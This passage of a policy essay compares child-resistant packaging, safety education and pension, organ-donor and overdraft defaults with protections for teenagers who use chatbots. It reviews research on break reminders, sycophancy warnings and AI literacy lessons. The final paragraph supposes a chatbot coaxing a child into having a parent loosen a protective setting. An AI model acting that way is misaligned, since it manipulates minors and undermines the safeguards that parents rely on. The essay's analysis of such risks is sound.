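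The caps probably did reduce aspirin poisonings and deaths. The size of the reduction is much less certain than for prescription drugs, because smaller bottles and changing sales make the aspirin figures harder to interpret. Rodgers's estimate of one-third is more believable than the 72% in the commission's publicity. Viscusi was right that adults' behaviour could reduce the benefit and that the raw decline proved little. His evidence does not establish that the caps were useless, let alone that they caused deaths.

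### Lulling measured directly

Better evidence on lulling comes from cigarette lighters, and Viscusi himself helped to collect it. In 1990 the manufacturer BIC paid for a trial in 200 homes with young children in New York, Chicago and Memphis to find out whether child-resistant lighters would make parents careless. *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations* (Viscusi and Dalafave, 2022) reports that after using the new lighters, parents rated the danger from lighters 38% lower and their concern with safety fell by 37%. Nearly half thought parents would be less careful about where they left the lighters. More than 80% agreed that the lighters would give them peace of mind and make safety talks with their children less necessary. Parents who trust a chatbot's teen mode might similarly stop discussing safety with their children.

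In the trial, 38% of the children could operate an ordinary lighter, but only 5% could operate the new child-resistant one. Even after allowing for careless storage, the researchers predicted that injuries would fall by 50–85%.

The United States required child-resistant lighters from 1994, and Viscusi and Dalafave checked the prediction against emergency department records from 1990 to 2019. Smoking declined over this period, so they compared the change in injuries among under-fives with the change among adults, whose injuries should reflect how many lighters were around. By this method, the rule reduced injuries to under-fives by 71%. Injuries among those aged 5 to 17 also fell by 38% relative to adults, although the rule was not designed for them. They had only four full years of data from before the rule, and in those years children's injuries were rising faster than adults', which weakens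 the comparison. Still, a fall this large leaves little doubt that the mechanism prevented more injuries than the loss of parental care caused.

Viscusi and Dalafave still describe the safety cap rules as counterproductive, but the lighter results make it harder to believe that safety devices generally are. Children can end up much safer even when parents become noticeably less careful, as long as the device works well and stays in use. Lighters have an advantage here because an adult can't simply leave the mechanism off, as they can with a bottle cap.

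### Pills that adults take out of the bottle

Adults defeat the packaging for many reasons besides misplaced trust. The most detailed evidence is in *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, 2020). From February to September 2017, five poison centres serving Arizona, Florida and Georgia asked callers how a child aged five or under had got hold of pills while unsupervised. Of 7,252 eligible callers, 4,496 took part.

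In a third of all cases, someone had already taken the medicine out of its original packaging. For prescription drugs the figure was 51.5%. About a third of the prescription cases involved loose pills, and another 17% involved pills in some other container. When adults had moved pills to another container, they had used a pill organiser, a box with a compartment for each day or dose, in two-thirds of cases and a sandwich-type plastic bag in another fifth, neither of which is very hard for a two-year-old to open.

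Agarwal and colleagues also asked why the pills were out of the bottle. The table shows the most common answers as a percentage of cases in each group.

| Reason | Parent's medicine | Grandparent's medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to another container, to remember to take it | 37% | 56% |
| Moved to another container, for travel | 34% | 11% |
| Loose because someone dropped it or left it out by accident | 38% | 50% |
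| Loose because someone was about to take it | 34% | 28% |

Adults take pills out of their packaging for ordinary reasons. A grandmother with six prescriptions uses a pill organiser because forgetting her heart medicine could harm her, and an organiser helps her remember it better than six bottles do. Grandparents' medicines accounted for 31% of the prescription cases but only 8% of the non-prescription cases. Adults had often moved epilepsy and diabetes medicines, which people take every day, into other containers, while opioids and drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder were more often loose. When a loose pill was meant for another child, such as an older brother or sister, it was usually out because someone was getting ready to take it.

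The 51.5% is a share of the cases that happen despite the caps, so it does not show that half of families empty their bottles or that the caps fail half the time. Callers may have been embarrassed to admit leaving pills out, which would make the true share higher. Callers from hospitals and other healthcare settings were less likely to take part, so the study probably missed some of the most serious cases.

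Caps can also stop working without anyone deliberately defeating them. In the commission's 1986 survey of prescription drug poisonings, parents mailed 382 of the containers to the agency for testing. CDC reported that 306 were child-resistant types and that 65% of those no longer worked. Sticky residue on the threads caused most of the failures in screw caps on liquid medicines. Adults had failed to close the cap properly in 18% of the poisoning incidents. The sample was not random, and containers involved in poisonings are more likely than others to be faulty, but a cap that passed its test when new may give much less protection after weeks of use at home.

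### Caps that adults will put back on

Officials were slow to treat adults' difficulty with the caps as a danger to children. In 1981, Palmisano cited "many disquieting reports" that adults were not closing the caps after use. He also relayed another researcher's proposal that the official test require a high success rate on an adult's first attempt, because people who struggled at first tended to give up on the caps. The commission held a hearing on changes to its tests in March 1983, but the panel of older adults described in the previous section became compulsory only in 1998. Meanwhile, patients found their own ways around the caps. A columnist for U.S. Pharmacist recalled a woman who used foil on her medicine container because she had smashed the cap off with a hammer.

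Both of Rodgers's studies end before this reform, so they measure the effect of caps that many older people could not open. Caps designed for older people could have protected children better, even if they were slightly easier for children to open.

Making a safeguard stricter can reduce protection if it annoys the adults who have to live with it. A cap that keeps out 95% of children but is so stiff that a third of adults leave it off would protect about 63% of children. A looser cap that keeps out only 85% of children, but that nine in ten adults close properly, would protect about 77%. A chatbot restriction that keeps interrupting homework would carry the same risk, since a parent can lift it in a moment and may never restore it.

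Packaging can also be designed to depend less on what adults do after opening it. Agarwal and colleagues favour child-resistant blister packs, which keep each pill sealed until someone takes it. Manufacturers' use of these packs for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, coincided with fewer poison centre calls and emergency visits involving young children. The researchers also suggest marking child-resistant packs with the days of the week, which would give people a reason to leave the pills in them. A child-resistant pill organiser would help less unless it closed itself, because adults would otherwise have to shut it properly every time.

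A flow restrictor, a small plastic valve that costs pennies, can slow the flow of liquid medicine from a bottle even when the cap is off. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids Isn't Widely Used* reports that manufacturers honoured a 2011 pledge to fit the valves to infants' and children's acetaminophen, but that cost concerns and inaction by regulators had kept the valves from spreading much further.

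## Warnings and teaching: poison stickers, home-safety lessons and chatbot reminders

The best argument for education is that a child can apply one lesson to many products. A child who has learned to leave strange tablets alone is safer around every bottle, including those in a friend's house and those no regulator thought of, while a safety cap protects a child only from the bottle it is on. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for medicines, because a teenager can use several chatbots in an evening and new ones keep appearing. Someone who has learned to distrust flattery from a machine can apply that lesson to all of them. Education also needs no age check, since an adult who receives it by mistake loses only a little time. Families make different decisions about these products, and education leaves those decisions to them.

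Researchers can test these claims by measuring what people know, what they do, or how many children come to harm. Knowledge is the easiest to measure and harm the hardest, so most research on education provides little evidence about harm.

### Mr. Yuk

In the 1970s, American poison centres gave parents stickers of a scowling green face called Mr. Yuk to put on dangerous products, so that children would learn to stay away from them. According to Mental Floss' *Mr. Yuk*, the campaign had distributed more than two million stickers by 1973, advertised during the 1975 Super Bowl, and was distributing 50 million a year by 1979.

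Researchers in New Zealand tested the stickers with families who had children aged two and three. *A controlled field trial of a poisoning prevention method* (1982) compared 583 families who received the stickers with 543 who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in poisonings or in how hazardous their homes were. The researchers gave three reasons: parents did not label all the poisons in their homes, many poisonings involved substances that could not carry a sticker, and the method clearly failed in a minority of cases. About 40% of users either never put the stickers on or had complaints about them.

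The trial could have missed a modest benefit. If, for example, one family in ten had a poisoning during the study, a trial of this size would probably miss any reduction smaller than about 40%. But on the same assumption, it would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as that of the child-resistant caps in Tacoma.

Northern New England Poison Center's *Do you remember Mr. Yuk?* gives further reasons to doubt the stickers. Even a well-trained child might conclude that a product without a sticker was safe to play with, and the face on the sticker may have attracted some children. The campaign also targeted young schoolchildren, although children between 13 months and two years old are at greatest risk. Similarly, if only some chatbots carry a warning, teenagers might wrongly assume that the others are safe.

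The New Zealand trial is better evidence about the stickers than the decline in poisoning deaths, because it compared families with and without stickers over the same period. Edward Krenzelok, who directed the Pittsburgh Poison Center, credited the stickers and safety caps with ending a period in which three to five children in the region died of poisoning in some years. But the two arrived at about the same time, and 99% Invisible attributes much of the national decline to the packaging.

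### Home-safety lessons and free equipment

Other programmes teach parents instead of toddlers. *The Effectiveness of Different Interventions to Promote Poison Prevention Behaviours* (Achana, Sutton and colleagues, 2015) combined 28 studies of such programmes, 20 of them randomised trials. Some programmes only taught parents about safety. Others also supplied free or cheap equipment such as cupboard locks, inspected the home, or fitted the equipment.

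Few trials compared these packages directly, so Achana and colleagues used a network meta-analysis, which links trials through the treatments they have in common. If one trial compares lessons with usual care, and another compares lessons plus free locks with usual care, researchers can use the method to estimate how much the locks add. The table shows the best-performing package for each of four safety practices.

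| Safety practice | Most effective package | Odds ratio against usual care (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Storing medicines safely | Education and equipment | 2.51 (1.01 to 6.00) |
| Storing other household products safely | Education, equipment, inspection and fitting | 2.52 (1.12 to 7.13) |
| Storing poisons of any kind safely | Education, equipment, inspection and fitting | 11.10 (1.60 to 141.50) |
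| Having the poison centre's telephone number | Education, equipment and inspection | 39.25 (2.19 to 687.10) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If half of families receiving usual care stored their medicines safely, an odds ratio of 2.51 would mean that about 72% of families receiving the package did, with an interval from just over 50% to 86%. The last two intervals are so wide that they show little more than some benefit. For household products, the paper gives a second estimate for the same package, 2.59, with an interval of 0.59 to 15.16, which is consistent with no effect.

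Education alone was not the most effective package for any practice, but equipment alone may not work. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* reanalysed these data and found that most packages improved the storage of household products, while free equipment without teaching did not. The evidence on that point is thin, but in one trial that Achana and colleagues included, no family given only equipment stored these products safely. Parents who are given a lock but don't know why it matters may never install it.

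An earlier Cochrane review, published by Kendrick and colleagues in 2012, pooled different programmes. Achana and colleagues report that it found education, with or without equipment, raised the odds of storing medicines safely by 53% and more than tripled the odds of having the poison centre's number. It found no significant improvement in keeping unspecified poisons out of reach.

These results are all about behaviour. Achana and colleagues analysed four kinds of storage and possession of a telephone number, but not poisonings. Safer storage should prevent some poisonings, but perhaps fewer than expected, given Scherz's evidence that careless storage did not distinguish families with a poisoned child from other families.

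### Why good advice may not prevent harm

The families who take part in safety programmes are often not the ones who most need them. *Network meta-analysis of multiple outcome measures* lists results from trials that compared teaching with usual care. In one, 76% of taught families stored medicines safely, compared with 66% of those given usual care. In three others, over 90% of both groups did so, leaving almost no room for teaching to help. Yet in another trial, only 4 of 57 families given usual care stored medicines safely. The trials may have measured storage differently, but careful parents are probably also more willing to join a safety study. Something similar may happen with chatbots, since the Pew survey found that parents in poorer households were less likely to have discussed chatbots with their teenagers.

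Parents who learn the lesson still have to apply it every time they use a medicine. A parent who takes one twice a day has to put the bottle away 730 times a year. If they remember 99% of the time, they still leave it out about seven times, and a toddler could be poisoned on any of those occasions. Attention also fades, so a new parent who thinks about poisoning whenever the medicine comes out may be thinking about other things a year later.

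In the earlier notation, these problems lower c and k. Suppose a school lesson about chatbots reaches 80% of the teenagers at risk, 40% of those still act on it six months later, and acting on it halves their risk. Harm then falls by 16%. That would make the lesson well worth giving, but it is much less than the 50% that a study of the most attentive pupils might report.

### California's reminder law

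When California first regulated companion chatbots, it relied heavily on warnings. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is interacting with AI even if no reasonable person would be misled, and every three hours it must give the break reminder described earlier. Operators must also state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A 2026 law replaces the bill's provisions for minors.

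A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night may never see the reminder. The duty to show it also applies only to users known to be minors, so it lacks one of education's main advantages, which is that nobody needs to establish the user's age.

SB 243 did contain some measures that change the product. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must take reasonable steps to stop sexually explicit images and suggestions from reaching users they know are minors. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. It would have required reminders for users of all ages at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that. Legislators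 dropped the limits on rewards and engagement and kept the three-hour reminder for minors.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will not show whether the notices led anyone to call a hotline.

Companies have also adopted break reminders voluntarily. OpenAI's example for ChatGPT was a pop-up that asked whether it was a good time for a break and offered two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Research on the effects of such prompts, including how many people stop chatting, is at an early stage. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that showed risk warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude. Users saw the warnings for only about a week, and the researchers cautioned that any changes in behaviour might have had other causes, such as different tasks or knowing that the study was about risk.

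### What "not human" reminders change

A reminder that a chatbot is not human is most useful to people who have forgotten or never knew, and few adults seem to be in that position. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

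In all three groups, 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label, so the label didn't reduce the rise even though nearly everyone remembered seeing it. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions cut the rise to 6.3 points, probably because that notice told people something they didn't already know. A companion app whose character has instructions to keep the user talking might therefore do better to disclose them than to repeat that the character is software. However, this is a guess from an experiment about politics, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice.

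A second experiment dealt with personal advice, which is closer to what worries parents. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was AI and not human. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version of this warning added a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

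The "not human" banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But participants remained about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The stronger warnings could still have made people slightly less convinced that they were right, because the margins of error for both included effects larger than 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

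Other research suggests that a reminder's effect depends on its wording and setting, and is not always the intended one. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who rated simulated conversations liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots described themselves as AI. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. That study also found signs of banner blindness, the habit of ignoring notices that always appear in the same place.

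Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The researchers cite studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots become attached despite knowing what they are talking to. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell the whole school. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it was meant to weaken. It could also make a lonely person feel lonelier. They fear that, in the most extreme case, it could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its world.

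Their starting point is well supported. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about teenagers and companion chatbots, also cites research in which users became attached while understanding that the system was artificial. The claim about confiding is less well supported. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more when they believed the chatbot was a person. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because the experiment did not test reminders on people who already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

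A "not human" reminder probably has very little effect on most users. It may upset some isolated teenagers, the users for whom a mistake would matter most, but no trial has shown this. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) suggests that it may be better not to interrupt people who are getting real support from a chatbot. A company could test its reminders by randomly varying their wording and timing and then asking users how they felt. The two large experiments above recruited adults and questioned them right after a single conversation, so they measured neither children's reactions nor harm.

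### Lessons about AI

Lessons have produced better results than labels, at least for schoolwork. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, in which they practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, these pupils and a comparison group solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers suggested a question to ask for each problem, but half of the suggestions left out important information.

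Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% in the comparison group. After accepting one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. They were also better at telling whether its answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. These differences are in what pupils did, so they are more convincing than questionnaire answers.

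The study's groups may have differed from the start, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop and 27 pupils who attended were absent for the test. Only 40 of the 116 pupils in the final analysis were in the comparison group. The workshop also did not cover how to recognise sycophancy or when to avoid AI, which matter more for a teenager who confides in a chatbot.

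A shorter lesson did worse. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19 to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text, taking about four minutes, that also covered its limitations and how to use it well. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong.

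Those who had read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. They accepted 49% of its wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of its correct answers, compared with 19%. Overall, they misjudged 43% of the answers and the other group misjudged 37.5%. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although 36 students are too few to be sure.

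Short lessons can do better than this. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports a randomised trial in which adults saw either an animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. Both formats lowered participants' trust in ChatGPT and made them less willing to ask it risky health questions, but they remained as willing as the comparison group to ask safer ones. However, the trial measured people's intentions rather than their later behaviour.

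Self-reports are even weaker evidence. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) surveyed pupils aged 12 to 17 in three schools before and after a single workshop, and measured changes in how much they said they knew. In the French study, pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and thinking skills did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. Schools would learn more about whether their lessons work by watching pupils use a chatbot.

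### Where teaching has no substitute

A default only works inside the product that contains it. It does not protect a 14-year-old who uses an older brother's account or whom the software mistakes for an adult. A locked default also ends when the child turns 18, which may be when they start using chatbots with fewer restrictions. They can still use anything they have learned about flattery, secrecy or asking a person for help.

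Education can also teach pupils to notice when a harmless-looking answer is wrong and ask again. No setting can make them do this, even a content filter that blocks dangerous answers.

The poison centre's telephone number is a good model for such lessons. Home-safety programmes did more to get that number into homes than to change how families stored their medicines. A parent needs to find it only once, whatever the child has swallowed. The equivalent for chatbots might be making sure every child knows which adult to tell when a conversation frightens them.

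## Pension, organ-donor and overdraft defaults

Unlike a medicine cap, which physically keeps most toddlers out, an ordinary default setting protects people only as long as they leave it alone. Employers, governments and banks have used such defaults for decades, with very different results. Automatic enrolment more than doubled the share of new staff saving for retirement at one American company. Opt-out laws have done much less for organ donation than their supporters hoped. American banks persuaded many of the customers who paid the most overdraft fees to give up a default meant to protect them.

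### Why people stay with a default

The simplest reason people stay with a default is that leaving it takes time and effort, and they put it off or never find out how. Lauren Willis's *When Nudges Fail* (2013) cites a survey of employees who had stayed with their retirement plan's default. Of these, 38% said they had never got round to choosing, 28% lacked information about the alternatives, and 19% did not know they could leave.

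Another 20% thought their employer had endorsed the default. People often treat a default as advice, especially when it comes from someone they expect to have their interests at heart. Because of loss aversion, they also mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so they are reluctant to give up a default once they think of it as theirs. They also tend to blame themselves more for harm that follows from something they did than from something they left alone. A parent would therefore worry more about being to blame after lifting a chatbot restriction than after leaving the settings alone.

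Without these forces, a default does very little. Willis describes an experiment in which the default had little or no effect on what participants chose. Leaving it was easy and obvious, participants had to decide on the spot, and they had no reason to read it as advice. In another experiment, low-income Americans had part of their tax refund put into savings by default, but they saved no more than people who had to opt in. Most had probably already decided how to spend the money.

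A teenager may respond to a default time limit more like those taxpayers than like an employee with a pension, who can forget about the pension for years. A teenager who wants to talk to a chatbot at midnight will run into the limit that same night.

### Automatic enrolment in pensions

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages, often with a contribution from the employer. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k) plan. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up, decide how much to contribute and pick their investments. From then on, the company automatically enrolled all new employees and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund. These employees could change the amount, switch funds or drop out at any time.

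Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year after automatic enrollment began with those hired in the year before, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Of those enrolled automatically, 86% were saving in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired earlier. The company had also abolished a one-year waiting period, but that seems to have mattered little. Among staff who had to sign up themselves, about 49% were saving after 15 to 27 months, whether or not they had had to wait a full year.

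Automatic enrolment raised participation most among the groups least likely to sign up. The rate rose from 22% to 81% among black employees and from 43% to 88% among white employees. Financial education at work appears to do less. Madrian and Shea cite two studies that linked it to participation rates 8 and 12 percentage points higher. They expected automatic enrolment to raise the company's overall rate by 25 points, from 61% to 86%, if later recruits behaved like the first ones. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different employers and used different methods.

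Inertia also kept people at a low contribution. Among automatically enrolled savers, 76% still paid in the default 3%, a rate that only about one in ten savers hired earlier had chosen. Savers contributed an average of 4.4% of pay, down from 7.4% in the earlier group. Average contributions across all new staff, including those who saved nothing, therefore rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. Madrian and Shea estimated that about one employee in eight would have joined anyway but at a different rate. They warned, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), that automatic enrolment could even reduce total savings within a few years.

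A chatbot company could cause the same problem by choosing a weak default. Some parents who would have picked a stricter setting may assume the company has worked out what is safe.

### What became of the savings

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured how much automatic policies raised long-run savings. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after a change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same final balance, after subtracting cash withdrawals and any employer contributions lost by leaving too soon.

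Automatic enrolment alone raised this rate by an average of 0.6% of income at four firms. Automatic increases added 0.2% at two firms that already had automatic enrolment, and introducing both at once added 0.8% at three others. The effect averaged 0.6% of income across all nine firms. The method used in early studies would have given 2.6%.

Much of the apparent benefit disappeared because employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up. Many people also changed jobs, and they often lost some of their employer's contributions when they did. On average, departing workers cashed out 42% of their balances. Far fewer employees accepted the automatic increases than early research had suggested. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third.

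Nine firms are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people behave in their next job as they did in their last. The gain, about $300 a year for someone earning $50,000, is still worth having but is much smaller than the jump in participation suggests. In the earlier notation, c was high, but job changes lowered k, and e fell because the other employees caught up.

Choi and colleagues consider the move between jobs a key weakness of the American system. Chatbot settings have a similar weakness, since a teenager's settings do not carry over to another company's product.

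### Organ donation

Under an opt-in law, people become organ donors after death only if they agreed while alive. Under an opt-out law, the state presumes they agreed unless they objected. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compared 11 European countries. Consent averaged about 15% in the four opt-in countries and 98% in the seven opt-out countries.

Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Only 42% agreed when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose without a default. This suggests that many people who never register have no real objection. But the 98% are people who did not refuse, and many of them may never have thought about it. Johnson and Goldstein estimated a far smaller effect on actual donations, an increase of about 16%.

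Later studies followed countries before and after a change in the law instead of comparing, say, Austria's hospitals with Denmark's. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) examined Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds that a person became a deceased donor were already rising by about 2.7% a year. After allowing for that trend and the pandemic, the researchers linked the switch to opt-out with a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a margin of error from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. The average effect was therefore probably close to zero in these countries, though the study covered only five.

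*Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* reports that consent in Wales recovered to 61% in the 18 months after the law changed, from a low of 46%. But consent also rose from 59% to 63% in the rest of the United Kingdom, where most people still had to opt in, so the change in the law may not explain all of the Welsh increase.

*Does changing defaults save lives* (2020), a systematic review, describes opt-out laws as a promising way to increase organ donations and transplants if governments also support bereaved families and improve hospital care. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* compared six countries that switched to opt-out laws between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in laws. Donations from deceased donors rose after the switch, but the study could not rule out chance.

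The newest evidence comes from England and the Netherlands, which both adopted opt-out laws in 2020. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that families in England agreed to donation in 69% of cases in 2020 and 57% in 2025. The number of deceased donors in England fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The pandemic and falling public confidence in the health service probably explain much of this, and a government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused the fall in consent. But the law did not produce the increase its supporters wanted.

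The Dutch government wrote to every adult and recorded those who did not answer as having "no objection" to organ donation. The letters also prompted many people to refuse. Among patients who could have become donors, the share registered as a "no" rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. Consent across all potential donors stayed at around 35%, although the number of donors reached a record 360 in 2024.

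In both countries, doctors still ask the family. When the law presumed consent and the patient had never recorded a decision, more than half of families refused. A default that nobody chose gives relatives little idea of what the patient wanted. Parents may be in a similar position with a chatbot restriction they did not choose. If their teenager demands that they lift it, they may not know why it is there or whether it is worth an argument.

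Donation also depends on whether hospitals have trained staff, intensive-care beds and a way of identifying donors in time, none of which a default can change. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* notes that Spain had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022, far more than England, which has a similar law.

Opt-out laws may also reduce living donation. Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson (2014), in *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*, compared 48 countries from 2000 to 2012 and found more deceased donors but fewer living donors under opt-out laws. People may be less willing to give a kidney if they think the law has solved the shortage, which would resemble the lulling effect. But countries with different laws also differ in many other ways, so the laws may not be the cause.

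### What the pooled studies show

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. This means roughly that if half of people choose something when they have to opt in, three-quarters will end up with it when they have to opt out. The effect varied widely between studies, and it was larger when people took the default as advice or as something they already had.

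*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. The average effect was 0.43, and it was larger for the group of nudges that includes defaults. Such averages can be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than disappointing ones. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the same data and reported a corrected average of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. The corrected evidence for the group that includes defaults was inconclusive.

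Defaults almost certainly have an effect in some settings. Publication bias cannot explain a rise in pension participation from 37% to 86% among thousands of employees. Choi and colleagues are sceptical about long-run savings, but they cite several other studies in which automatic enrolment greatly increased participation. Still, an effect of 0.68 is probably too high a forecast for a new default in a new setting.

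Nudges also tend to do worse outside academic journals. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) found that nudges in published academic trials increased the target behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two teams working with American government agencies. Much of the gap came from journals' preference for small trials with large effects. Most of the government trials tested letters, emails and similar messages, and hardly any changed a default, so their results are a better guide to what happens when a company emails parents to suggest turning on an optional control.

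### How banks undid the overdraft default

If an American bank customer makes a $20 purchase from an empty account, the bank may cover it and charge a fee. The median fee in 2006 was $27, equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000% on a $20 loan repaid after a week. Most customers never paid such fees. The 14% who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90% of them, and they were disproportionately poor and from ethnic minorities.

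In 2010 the Federal Reserve changed the default so that banks could no longer charge for overdrafts from cash machines or one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had signed up for overdraft cover. Without it, the bank would normally decline the payment and charge no fee. The regulators explicitly relied on research into pension enrolment and expected most customers to stay with the default. They particularly wanted to help people who overdrew repeatedly.

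Willis reports that many of those people soon left the default. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied a small group of large banks, where 15% of all accounts had overdraft cover by the end of 2010. Among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, 45% had cover, rising to 66% at the banks that signed up the most customers. By 2012, some of the large banks were signing up more than half of new customers. By one industry estimate, banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%.

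A bank could truthfully have announced that 85% of customers had kept the default without revealing how many of the customers most at risk had left it. Companies' figures for how many teenagers keep their protective settings, including Instagram's figures for its teen accounts, should be checked for the same omission.

Banks managed this by turning the usual advantages of a default against it.

| What usually holds people in a default | What banks did |
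|---|---|
| Effort | Provided prepaid reply cards and a button on cash machines, and telephoned frequent overdrafters |
| Putting off the decision | Made online customers accept or refuse cover before they could see their accounts |
| Implied endorsement | Told customers that most people preferred to have cover |
| Loss aversion | Urged existing customers not to "lose" their protection |

Banks made staying in the default more tiresome than opting in to overdraft coverage. They kept asking customers who had said no, and in one survey almost half of those who signed up did so at least partly to stop the marketing. New customers often had to tick either "yes" or "no", so they could not keep the default by doing nothing. Regulators had allowed this, and their own model form included both boxes.

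Customers were also confused about what they were buying. Nearly two-thirds of those who signed up said they wanted to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the new rule did not affect. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for a declined debit card payment, although no such fee existed. In a 2012 survey, more than half of people who had paid a fee covered by the rule did not believe they had signed up.

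More than 75% of people who had overdrawn said they would rather have a payment declined than pay a $35 fee, so it is hard to believe that most frequent overdrafters left the default because it did not suit them. Some customers may have had good reasons to want overdraft cover, such as needing petrol far from home, and Willis does not claim that everyone who signed up was worse off.

### Willis's conditions applied to chatbots

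Willis calls a default "slippery" when people leave it more readily than its designers intended. She says this is likely under four conditions: a firm has a strong enough reason to oppose the default, it can reach users when they are able to leave, users find the choice confusing, and they are unsure what they want. Confusion and uncertainty can also make a default stick, because people who do not know what to choose tend to follow whoever is guiding them. In a pension plan that is usually an employer who wants them to save, but at a bank it was someone who wanted them to leave the default.

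The firm's motive is therefore the most important condition. Credit card companies faced a very similar default for fees on spending above a card's limit, but most did little to undermine it. The law had also capped those fees, so persuading customers to leave the default was not worth the expense.

Chatbot companies have mixed motives. A daily time limit could reduce a company's subscription or advertising revenue, especially if its app is built around long emotional conversations rather than used mainly for homework. But lawsuits and bad publicity give companies a reason to keep children safe. A company that designs its own teen mode will probably choose restrictions it finds acceptable. It has more reason to undermine restrictions that a legislature imposes, particularly if they reduce how long children use the product.

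A chatbot company can already reach the child through its product, whereas banks had to station staff beside cash machines. Just as a conversation gets interesting, the chatbot could mention that it would be able to remember all this tomorrow if a parent changed one setting. Training the chatbot to keep people talking could produce such remarks even if nobody wrote a sales script.

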